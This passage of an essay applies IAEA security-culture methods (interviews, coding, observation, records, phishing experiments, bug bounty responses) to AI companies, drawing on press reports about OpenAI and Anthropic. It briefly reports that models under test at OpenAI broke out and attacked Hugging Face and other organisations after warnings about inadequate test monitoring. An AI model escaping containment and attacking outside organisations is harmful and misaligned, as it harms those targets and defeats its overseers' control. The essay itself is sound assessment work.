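The IAEA asks for interviewees who know the subject and are willing to talk, rather than a random sample, and lets them recommend others. This makes interviewers more likely to hear about the copying, but it leaves out people who would rather not discuss it.

### A short guide for an AI company

A semi-structured interview needs a guide, which lists topics and questions that the interviewer can reorder or rephrase. One of the IAEA's sample questions is about where security ranks among the organisation's priorities. Most employees know where it is supposed to rank, so they may repeat the official answer. Asking what happened the last time a particular situation arose is more likely to show how much priority security gets in practice.

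| Question | Follow-up | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What do you work with that a rival would most like to have? | Who else can get at it? | Whether the person believes in a threat |
| Tell me about the last time a security rule slowed you down. | What did you do next? | Workarounds and exceptions |
| How would you get to see the results of a project you aren't on? | Would anyone mind? | Unwritten rules on access |
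| How do people here decide what they can tell a friend at another company? | Has it ever gone wrong? | Protection of algorithmic insights |
| Has a release ever had an open security problem shortly before the date? | Who had the last word? | The enacted priority |
| What happened the last time a colleague reported a security problem? | How did it turn out for the colleague? | Whether reporting feels safe |
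| What should I have asked you? | Who else should I talk to? | Gaps in the guide |

The IAEA warns interviewers against explaining a question by giving an example. If the interviewer mentions personal laptops, the interviewee will talk about laptops. It also warns against rushing to fill a pause, since people often use the silence to say more. Interviewers should compare notes after each session and improve the interview guide. In a small laboratory, however, each additional person who reads the notes may recognise the speaker.

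The interviewer and interviewee shouldn't be friends or belong to the same chain of command. In a company of 200 people that may rule out most colleagues, so an outsider would often be a better choice. The company then has to decide whether the outsider may hear about unfixed flaws. The IAEA prefers recording to note-taking if the interviewee agrees, but the recordings would document the company's weaknesses, so a commercial transcription service would be a poor choice.

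### Coding the answers

After the interviews, the IAEA has the team read the transcripts or notes and hold a brainstorming session about what might explain what people said. The session is a good source of ideas, but a persuasive colleague can steer it. Social scientists usually start with a more systematic step called coding, in which they label each passage of a transcript according to written definitions.

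For an AI company, one label might be "date over security". It could cover a speaker's account of a particular occasion when a release or test date determined a security decision, but not general complaints about pace. Some labels can come from the IAEA's list of characteristics and others from the transcripts.

To check that the definitions are clear, two people code the same passages without consulting each other. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

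κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each applied the label at random at their usual rate. Suppose they read 100 passages. Both apply the label to 20 and both withhold it from 60, so they agree on 80%. The first coder alone applies it to 12 and the second alone to 8. The first therefore used the label on 32% of passages and the second on 28%, and by chance they would agree on 0.32 × 0.28 + 0.68 × 0.72, or about 58%. Kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. Many researchers want at least 0.6, though that threshold is only a convention. These two coders should discuss the 20 disputed passages, tighten the definition and try again on new ones.

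When a label is rare, kappa can be low even though coders agree on most passages. If two coders each apply a label to 5 of 100 passages, but only 2 of those passages are the same, they agree on 94% of passages, yet kappa is 0.37. The most serious admissions in interviews are probably rare, so assessors should read those passages together whatever the kappa.

Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. For example, two security engineers might hear defiance in a remark that researchers would recognise as a joke. Pairing a coder from security with one from research would reveal some of these differences in interpretation.

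### The Gladstone studies

Outsiders conducted the best-known interviews about security in AI companies. In November 2022 the US State Department commissioned a study of AI risks from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs government officials, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The study, published in March 2024 as *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people. They included American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, AI safety organisations and computing experts, as well as "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies.

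In the study mentioned earlier, many technical staff privately judged their laboratories' security inadequate. TIME reported that the interviewees included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and that the concerns were published without identifying the person or the company. The four companies did not immediately respond to TIME.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their companies were on a safe path. If worried people sought the interviewers out, a reader could learn from the interviews what the worries were, but not reliably how many people shared them. Because the companies' names are withheld, a reader also can't tell whether several complaints concern the same laboratory, and no company can answer for itself.

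Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. His brother Edouard, Gladstone's technology chief, said a laboratory's security official had told him he wasn't worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the laboratory's own had appeared in China. The official apparently assumed that anyone who stole a model would release it publicly. A survey would be unlikely to uncover this assumption, which matters more than staff working in a café. But the newspaper got the story third-hand, and the official might have told it differently.

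Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department called Gladstone's work one of many sources and said the work did not explicitly represent the government's views. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who already agreed with most of the findings, judged that they would not convince an informed sceptic, though *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) was otherwise fairly complimentary. His judgement seems right, given how little a sceptic could check.

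For their April 2025 follow-up, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed over 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at AI companies, former intelligence officers, special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. In their most specific account, they name OpenAI. A former researcher there said that he knew of one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and that internal testers had found another that would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. The second was recorded in OpenAI's documentation and Slack channels. He said that security teams and managers knew of both flaws, that the flaws went unaddressed for months, and that he still didn't know whether anyone had fixed them. Harris and Harris do not include a reply from OpenAI with this account.

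This is one man's word, but anyone with access to the old Slack channels could verify it by comparing the date of the first report with the date of the repair.

Harris and Harris believe that most laboratory executives underestimate how good foreign spies are. Another former OpenAI researcher objected that the company's leaders understood the danger and didn't care, because weak security would hurt them little and falling behind would hurt them a lot. He called this "just my guess". The two explanations for weak security call for different remedies, since a briefing from an intelligence agency might help executives who underestimate spies but not those who already understand the danger and accept it. Interviews with former staff can't settle which explanation is true. Several researchers also told Harris and Harris that security had improved somewhat over the previous year.

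Harris and Harris write that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. A former defence official with experience in counterintelligence gave them a similar assessment. He may be right, but staff interviews are poor evidence on this point, because employees can know about a security weakness but seldom know who exploited it. The brothers want the government to help secure AI development and offer to brief officials in person, so they have some interest in the problem being large.

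### Aschenbrenner's memo

Most other evidence from staff has come through journalists or from former employees writing under their own names. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Three people described the memo to Reuters, whose November 2026 report appeared in NDTV and other outlets.

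Aschenbrenner gave the memo to some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. In 2024 it dismissed Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. The memo is less likely to reflect a grievance than his later statements about OpenAI, because he wrote it before he lost his job. It shows that he warned some board members about espionage in 2023, but not that the warning was accurate.

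His later essay series, Situational Awareness, argues that at the current level of security even North Korea could obtain the most advanced models. Much of this argument rests on how valuable the model weights are to a thief, and would also apply to a company with excellent security habits. The memo and the accounts of people who read it are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's staff did.

Harris and Harris quote a researcher at an unnamed laboratory who said that colleagues joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably reading everything. The joke is almost the same as the title of Aschenbrenner's memo. One may have come from the other, or people at two laboratories may have made the same joke independently. An assessor who counted the joke and the memo as independent reports of bad security could easily be counting one person twice.

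### Warnings inside OpenAI

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. According to the article, which DT Next reprinted, executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Months after the emails, models under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

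The article says that the company ignored the employees, but it also reports that executives answered them. The answer is more revealing than silence would have been, because it shows that someone in authority had to choose between two conflicting goals and chose the release date. The Times had seen messages from the exchange, so this part of the account doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company took any security concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues and had slowed some AI development. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" in changing its security practices. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

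Hindsight still affects this evidence, even though the emails predate the attack. Staff in a large company send many warnings, and managers reject some of them for good reasons. After a disaster, people who predicted it have a strong motive to come forward, and reporters have a reason to listen. Suppose staff raised 100 concerns about testing in a year, managers dealt properly with 90, and one of the other 10 preceded the attack. Newspapers would report that one. A different company might have neglected 50 of 100 and by luck avoided an attack. To judge the culture, an assessor would need the whole list of warnings, including those that came to nothing. The two employees did say that workers had raised concerns about testing for months and that managers dismissed them or acted too slowly each time. That suggests a pattern, but the evidence for it is again only what the two remember.

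The Reuters report in NDTV cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three of Reuters's sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems.

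This last detail is valuable because it describes a habit instead of an attitude. The sources describe no rule requiring researchers to leave the tools insecure. Researchers changed the tools to get their work done, and the company had not made checking those changes a regular part of the job.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, invests heavily in security, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. The word "now" makes the reply compatible with the sources' account of the past. Two people also told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change course. One of them said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was prioritising security in practice, because those engineers would presumably have been working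 on other things.

The Reuters report begins with former employees who say they were not surprised when OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room. People who say this after the event may well be sincere, but the claim is easy to make, and they might have said the same about almost any breach. Their complaints from 2022 would be much better evidence if someone produced the messages.

Reprinted articles can make the evidence look larger than it is. DT Next carried the Times's article and NDTV carried Reuters's, so counting headlines would give far more reports than witnesses. Reuters's five sources might also include one or both of the two employees the Times cited.

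### Robinson's essay

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, cited earlier as an example of stated values, and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. He thinks leading AI companies should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI could easily check this against its personnel files.

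The essay is about safety culture more than security culture, and it isn't another report of weak protection against theft. But the habit it describes, of fixing faults after release, would also affect security. A company can repair a chatbot that gives dangerous advice and make it safer for the next user, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

OpenAI responded that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before the essay appeared. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct", and said Robinson hadn't arrived with fixed opinions about AI destroying humanity.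 Achiam's agreement carries some weight because he had more to lose than someone outside the company.

Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said that the decision to speak was his alone. Hiring a firm is no reason to disbelieve him, but it is a reminder that he chose his examples, whereas an interviewee also has to answer questions about other cases.

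### Who speaks and who stays silent

The staff who have spoken under their own names are mostly researchers and safety staff, often as they were leaving. Jan Leike complained about safety culture when he left his post as OpenAI's head of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no particular reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Neither statement reveals much about how staff handle secrets, and the security engineers who would know have said much less in public.

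Staff who stay at a company have reasons not to speak publicly. Jeremie Harris told TIME that many of his interviewees expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they went public. Someone who hopes to fix a problem from the inside may keep quiet for years, making the company look better than it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. A former researcher also told Harris and Harris that companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

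Confidentiality agreements affect what people say as well as whether they speak. A former employee who may not describe internal systems can still say that leaders put speed first, so the public hears much more about priorities than about particular flaws. When a witness does give details, publishing them may help an attacker. Harris and Harris blacked out part of their description of the first OpenAI flaw, presumably for that reason. The redaction is prudent, but it removes details another expert would need to judge how serious the flaw was.

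Unlike complaints about pay or management, testimony about security may itself be a breach of security. An employee with a strong sense of ownership would report a flaw internally and hesitate to discuss it with a journalist, so public testimony may leave out some of the most careful staff. The possibility of a breach also makes the company's response hard to interpret. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* and other outlets reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. OpenAI may have been enforcing its security policy, as employees had long asked it to do, or frightening its critics. Even if it was enforcing the policy, colleagues might take the dismissals as a warning against criticism.

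Nearly all the detailed testimony concerns OpenAI, and it is tempting to conclude that OpenAI has the worst culture. It might have. The Times reported that OpenAI's models were responsible for the largest known number of worrying incidents, and Kokotajlo told the newspaper that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, before adding that other companies were not much better. But the number of public reports R depends on more than culture:

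R = N × w × s

The number of staff accounts in the press equals the number of current and former staff, multiplied by the share who have witnessed a serious problem and the share of those witnesses who end up in the press. If a company had 5,000 current and former staff, of whom 10% had seen a serious problem and 1% of those spoke to the press, there would be five accounts. If a second company had 1,000, of whom 30% had seen a serious problem but only 0.5% of those spoke, there would be one or two. Judged by the number of accounts, the first company would look more than three times as bad, although its staff would be only a third as likely to have seen a serious problem.

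The proportion of staff who speak publicly could differ between companies for many reasons. A famous company attracts more reporters, and an incident such as the Hugging Face attack prompts people who had kept quiet to speak. A company where staff argue openly may produce more critics than one where they fear losing their shares. Mowshowitz, who talks to staff at several companies, finds a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than elsewhere, though he says much of Anthropic doesn't share it. He can compare only the people who talk to him. A fair comparison would need the same interview guide at each company and interviewees whom the company had not chosen.

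## Observation, security records and field experiments

Surveys and interviews depend on what staff are willing to tell an assessor. An assessor who sits in on a meeting, or checks who can still open an old project's files, learns what people did even if they would not have admitted it. The IAEA lists this as an advantage of observation, but warns that observation does not explain why people behave as they do.

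### Watching people at work

The IAEA uses the term "management observation" for a check in which a manager works through a list of yes-or-no questions about security arrangements, such as whether top managers visit the guard posts and whether few people miss security training. This resembles a formal audit, and a site could pass it even if the staff resented the rules. Cultural observation examines the norms behind the arrangements, such as how people treat a colleague who delays a job by asking about security.

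A passive observer only watches and takes notes. An active observer also asks questions, such as why someone followed a procedure and what would have happened if they hadn't. The questions may reveal people's reasons, but they also remind everyone that an assessment is going on.

The IAEA wants observers to write up their notes within 24 hours and to keep facts apart from interpretation. In one of its examples, a security officer makes contractors take off their coats before a check but lets staff keep theirs on. An observer can see that the officer treats the two groups differently but can only infer that the officer trusts staff more, since there could be another reason, such as a rule that applies only to visitors. In an AI company, the equivalent might be a manager who questions every access request from a contractor but approves researchers' requests without reading them.

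An observer who attends a launch review instead of a budget meeting has already guessed where the culture will show. The IAEA therefore seems too generous when it says that observation need not start from a hypothesis, which could introduce bias. The IAEA itself lists observer bias among the method's limitations, and it recommends having several people watch the same thing and compare their conclusions.

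Comparing observers' notes can also help estimate how much they missed. Suppose Ana and Ben separately watch the same week of meetings. Ana notes 12 occasions when somebody dismissed a security question, Ben notes 10, and 6 occasions are on both lists. Ben therefore caught half of Ana's 12. If he caught half of all the occasions, there were about 20, and the two of them recorded 16. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly. The calculation assumes that Ana and Ben worked independently and that every occasion was equally easy to notice. In practice they would probably both notice a loud argument and both miss an awkward silence, so the true number is likely to be above 20.

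People usually perform better when they know someone is watching, and adding observers doesn't solve this problem. The IAEA therefore considers observations recorded earlier, such as notes from last year's emergency drill, often more reliable than those made during a well-publicised assessment. However, these earlier records may leave out what the assessor wants to know because they were written for another purpose.

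An assessor can also compare behaviour before and after the assessment is announced. If teams give up 300 unused permissions in the week after the announcement, they probably already knew about them.

### What to watch in an AI company

The IAEA recommends watching training sessions, drills, shift changes, pre-task briefings, post-task reviews, and general meetings of managers, staff and contractors. At meetings, it wants observers to note whether managers mention security, whether the security experts take an active part, whether anyone questions assumptions about risk, and whether people who improve security get public credit. AI companies have few shift changes, but they have occasions that serve similar purposes.

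| Occasion | What to note | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Launch review | Who raises an open security problem, who answers, and whether the date moves | A smaller group may have settled the matter beforehand |
| Onboarding | What colleagues tell a newcomer after the official training, including which rules they say nobody follows | Colleagues will be more careful in front of an observer |
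| Company chat channels | How people react when someone posts a password or admits a mistake | Sensitive conversations may take place in private messages |
| Incident drill | Whether researchers stop their work when security staff ask them to | Stopping costs less when everyone knows it is a drill |
| End of a project | Whether anyone gives up access they no longer need | An automatic system may do it for them |

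A launch review is probably the most useful of these, because security and the release date are most likely to conflict there. Onboarding is the next most useful if Schein was right that groups pass on their assumptions by teaching newcomers.

Much of the work happens on screens, so an observer watching a researcher at a desk sees little more than typing. The chat archive holds months of behaviour from before anyone announced an assessment. Reading it raises privacy problems, and staff who discover that assessors are studying their jokes and other informal messages will move those conversations elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would be to read only messages sent before the announcement, in channels open to the whole company. The assessor would still see unpublished research, which adds to the insider risk.

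In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. People who stay for months see far more than those who visit for a week, and staff may get used to them and relax. To judge security culture, the evaluators would need to attend launch reviews, read internal channels and have permission to report on habits as well as models. If the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, staff will also draw conclusions about its priorities.

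### Records of ordinary work

Staff leave traces of their habits without anyone observing them. The table lists four kinds of record that an AI company could use. (Credentials are passwords and access keys, which programmers sometimes leave by mistake in code that they publish.)

| Record | What it may show | What else could change it | How to improve the figure without improving security |
|---|---|---|---|
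| Time taken to remove unused access | Whether teams look after what they control | A reorganisation; automatic expiry; poor staff lists | Remove access on time and restore it the next day |
| Overdue security fixes | Whether teams make time for security | A new scanner that finds more faults; a slow supplier | Reclassify serious faults as minor to get a later deadline |
| Self-reported mistakes | Whether staff feel safe admitting them | The number of mistakes; a simpler form | Report trivial mistakes, or none |
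| Credentials in public code | How careful programmers are | The amount of code published; software that blocks such errors | Publish less code |

The IAEA says a good indicator measures what it is supposed to measure, resists manipulation and means the same thing to different groups. Judging by the last two columns, none of these records meets all three criteria. Security exceptions are probably most revealing around launches, but they have a similar weakness, because a team can avoid a recorded exception by breaking the rule without asking.

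The average time to remove people's access after they leave a project can mislead even when calculated honestly, because it includes only people whose access has ended. Suppose ten people leave, and the company removes access for six of them after two days, but the other four still have access after 60 days. The average would be two days. A better measure would be the share who still had access after a week, which is 40%.

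Self-reported mistakes are the hardest to interpret. Two companies' security teams could each receive 40 reports in a year, one because staff made 200 mistakes and reported 20% of them, the other because staff made 50 and reported 80%. A rise in reports could mean that staff trust the company more or that they are making more mistakes.

An assessor can tell these explanations apart by checking whether staff reported mistakes that were also detected in another way. If monitoring software detected 20 mistakes and staff had already reported 15 of them, the reporting rate for that kind of mistake is about 75%. This method works for misplaced files and careless downloads, but not for a remark at a conference, which no software will detect.

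Outsiders can count the credentials exposed in a company's public code without the company's help. But companies that publish more projects have more chances to expose credentials, and software that blocks the error can lower the count without making anyone more careful. The response to an exposure may reveal more, such as how quickly someone cancelled the key and whether the programmer or an outsider reported the mistake.

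All these records become less useful once managers turn them into targets, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Teams rewarded for reporting more mistakes will report trivial ones, such as unlocked screens, and teams rewarded for having fewer will stop reporting them. Rewards for outsiders can have the same effect. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the open-source software project curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because it was receiving so many unreliable ones, some of them generated with AI.

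It is probably safest to keep such figures out of decisions about bonuses and promotions, and to check each one against another that would expose manipulation. For example, if the number of reported mistakes doubles but staff still report only a quarter of the mistakes that monitoring detects, the extra reports are unlikely to reflect greater trust.

### The UC San Diego Health experiment

The IAEA prefers indicators of what an organisation does to improve security over counts of what has gone wrong. A large experiment suggests that training is a poor indicator of this kind, though it is the obvious candidate because it is easy to count and nearly every large company provides it.

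*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. About once a month, the organisation sent its staff a fake email designed to make them click on a link. The analysis covers 19,789 full-time employees, whom the organisation had randomly divided into five groups of about 3,950. An employee's group determined what they saw after clicking.

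| Group | What appeared after a click | Training sessions completed | Average share who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An error page that did not mention phishing | None | 13.8% |
| Generic static | A page of general tips | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Generic interactive | Questions about a sample email | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Contextual static | Tips about the email the person had just received | 24.2% | 12.0% |
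| Contextual interactive | Questions about that email | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The last column averages the results for ten emails, counting each equally. Across the four trained groups, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. For every 1,000 people who received an email, the training prevented about 17 clicks, but about 120 still occurred.

After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 14%. But an attacker often needs only one person to click. If ten employees receive an average email and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is about 77% without the training and 72% with it.

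The effect is so small partly because people saw the training only if they clicked, and in a typical month about 10% did. Even then, more than half of the training sessions lasted 10 seconds or less, and people completed only 24% of them. The 1.7 points therefore measure what the organisation gained by running the programme, not how much someone could learn by studying the material properly.

In the interactive groups, people who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who had not. They may have learned from the session, or they may have been more conscientious employees to begin with. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who completed a static page showed no such improvement. Each further static session a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, though only people who kept clicking could complete several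 sessions.

The organisation also required everyone to take a general security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked. People who had last taken it more than a year earlier did about as well as those who had finished it within the past month.

This part of the study was not an experiment, since nobody had assigned the dates at random. It also had no comparison group of people who had never taken the course, because the analysis left out anyone the organisation had never assigned to it. If the course gave everyone a small, permanent benefit, the results would look the same. Ho and colleagues think this unlikely because people's knowledge faded within months in earlier studies.

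Other workplace studies are no more encouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training employees after they clicked on a phishing email did not make them more resistant, and could even make them more susceptible. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary, trained employees did no better than those who had only received an email warning them of the consequences of failing again, so the benefit seems to come mostly from the reminder.

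Many earlier studies had found that training worked well, but most of those took place in laboratories, where volunteers set aside time to learn.

### Completion rates and click rates as measures of culture

The results don't quite prove that training completion is useless as a sign of culture, because a measure can reveal a company's attitude even if it has no effect on security. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. The training may have worked, or organisations that cared about security may have done more of everything, including training.

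In the San Diego data, however, individuals who missed the deadline for a compulsory course clicked no more often than their colleagues, even though missing it would seem to show a poor attitude. Completion is also weak evidence of how much a company cares about security when regulators and insurers expect the training, because a company that doesn't care will still provide it.

A completion target could lead managers to choose the generic static page, which had the highest completion rate, over the generic interactive exercise, which had the lowest. Yet the interactive exercise had a slightly lower click rate, by 0.3 points.

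Click rates also depend on the message sent. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change to the holiday policy. A security team could therefore report a seventeenfold improvement by switching from the second message to the first. Two companies can compare click rates only if they send the same messages, and one company can track its own progress only if it keeps a control group. The count itself may also be wrong. In two early months, some of the apparent clicks at San Diego came from Microsoft's software opening links to check them, and Ho and colleagues had to remove these.

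A single test is also a bad way to pick out careless employees. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people didn't click on the first seven emails but clicked on the last.

What people do when they notice a suspicious email might be a better measure of culture. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports helped detect new phishing campaigns quickly, that the company could handle the extra work, and that employees kept reporting over a long period. Reporting an email is closer to what the IAEA means by ownership than deleting it, because reporting protects colleagues and not only the recipient.

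AI researchers might click on phishing links less often than hospital staff, but they probably don't like training pages any more than hospital staff do. An AI company could run experiments on habits that matter more to it, such as sending half its teams a monthly list of their unused permissions and comparing the two halves after six months. Ho and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 2,100 people in each group, so a laboratory of 200 could detect only very large effects unless it joined other companies in running the same trial.

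### Reactions to outside testers

When outside testers report proof that a company's defences failed, its response shows how it behaves without time to prepare. Many companies invite such reports through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for disclosing security flaws responsibly. OpenAI states on its security page that it values "the input of hackers acting in good faith".

In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had broken into some of the company's internal systems. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid $6,500. But Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to the testers on Slack that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, according to a New York Times article in DT Next. One of the researchers said they felt OpenAI was angry with them.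 Stuckey later apologised.

The quick repair suggests that the engineers took the report seriously. Stuckey's remark suggests irritation, though not necessarily with criticism itself, since the testers had got into real employees' accounts and most people in his job would have been alarmed. The remark would matter more if OpenAI's own staff saw it, because an engineer who had found a flaw might then hesitate to demonstrate it. His apology also counts as evidence, because leaders who admit mistakes make it easier for others to admit theirs. One message and one apology are very little evidence for judging a culture.

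In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's chats on a device an attacker had already compromised. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, told the Times that the report languished in OpenAI's official bug bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low.

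If his account is right, individuals at OpenAI cared about the problem, but the official route failed and he had to rely on personal connections. A researcher without friends at the company would presumably still have been waiting. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. The dates of the original report and the first reply would show which account is right.

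The payments look small beside OpenAI's advertised maximum, which the company raised from $20,000 to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Hacktron received 6.5% of the new maximum. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let people read private chats, and describes OpenAI's rewards as fairly low compared with its competitors'. OpenAI broke no promise, because the maximum was for exceptional findings, but researchers would have learned more about its priorities from the typical payment.

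Anthropic faced a similar test in October 2026, when the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had reached some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through other firms' software. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. This statement does not show how much of the activity the monitoring missed.

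Inc. Russia, citing The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic also switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps. The shutdown is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than any statement, because it must have inconvenienced the people who used those services. However, sales and personnel software is easier to do without than a training cluster in the week before a launch.

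Anthropic was less welcoming towards the testers. It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the consequences for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. A company has good reason to want a full account of what an intruder did, so the accusation may reflect care as much as defensiveness. Alex Stamos, who is responsible for information security at the AI company Cognition, called the finding serious and thought Anthropic could have handled its outside suppliers better.

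On 2 November OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). In OpenAI's example, a flaw that had earned $6,500 could now earn $51,577 if it received the highest basic reward for a critical flaw in a core product, $30,000, and bonuses for report quality, loyalty and priority. OpenAI also promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days, but this appears to exclude Hacktron and Objective-See, because the press had already reported their payments in September.

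The most interesting change is the quality bonus, which adds 15% for a reliable demonstration that helps engineers understand a flaw and its impact. In July, OpenAI's head of security had complained about how far testers went to demonstrate a flaw. The bonus doesn't contradict that complaint, since a good demonstration need not involve employees' accounts, but it does encourage testers to demonstrate the flaws they find.

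OpenAI also announced that Cathedral, which Anthropic had just accused of breaking its rules, would help test OpenAI's systems. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* quotes Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI for setting an important example, as one would expect from a new partner. According to NDTV, OpenAI announced this new round of security work after Reuters asked it about employees' complaints. The company is very unlikely to have arranged all of the work in response to a reporter's questions, but the timing makes it hard to separate concern about security from concern about publicity.

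The same TechRadar article raises a doubt about the earlier evidence from Reuters's source, who said that in August OpenAI had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security. TechRadar says the company asked a quarter of its developers to "set aside some time" to find and fix weaknesses. If both reports describe the same initiative, OpenAI may have given up much less engineering time than it first appeared. Records of how those engineers spent their hours would show how much time went to security.

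Higher rewards are weak evidence of a better culture, because they cost a large company little and a few executives can approve them. They will also bring in more reports, good and bad, so report counts will no longer be comparable with those from earlier years.

These cases are not a fair basis for ranking the two companies, though Anthropic would probably come out ahead for speed. The flaws were different, and reports that a company handled well rarely reach a newspaper. A fair comparison would use each company's complete log of outside reports, including how long people waited for a first reply and how long each repair took. It would also help to know whether researchers came back with a second flaw, as they presumably would if the company had treated them well. Repeat reports to OpenAI are now harder to interpret because the company has introduced a five-tier loyalty programme that pays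 researchers to return.

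## Published policies, outside scorecards and audits

Anyone can read the policies an AI company publishes, but few outsiders will see its access logs or its complete file of bug reports. Document review, which the IAEA recommends alongside surveys, interviews and observation, is inexpensive and interrupts nobody's work. An assessor inside the company can also read minutes, incident reports and the security exceptions that managers have approved, while outsiders mostly have to rely on documents the company wrote for outside readers.

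### How to read a policy

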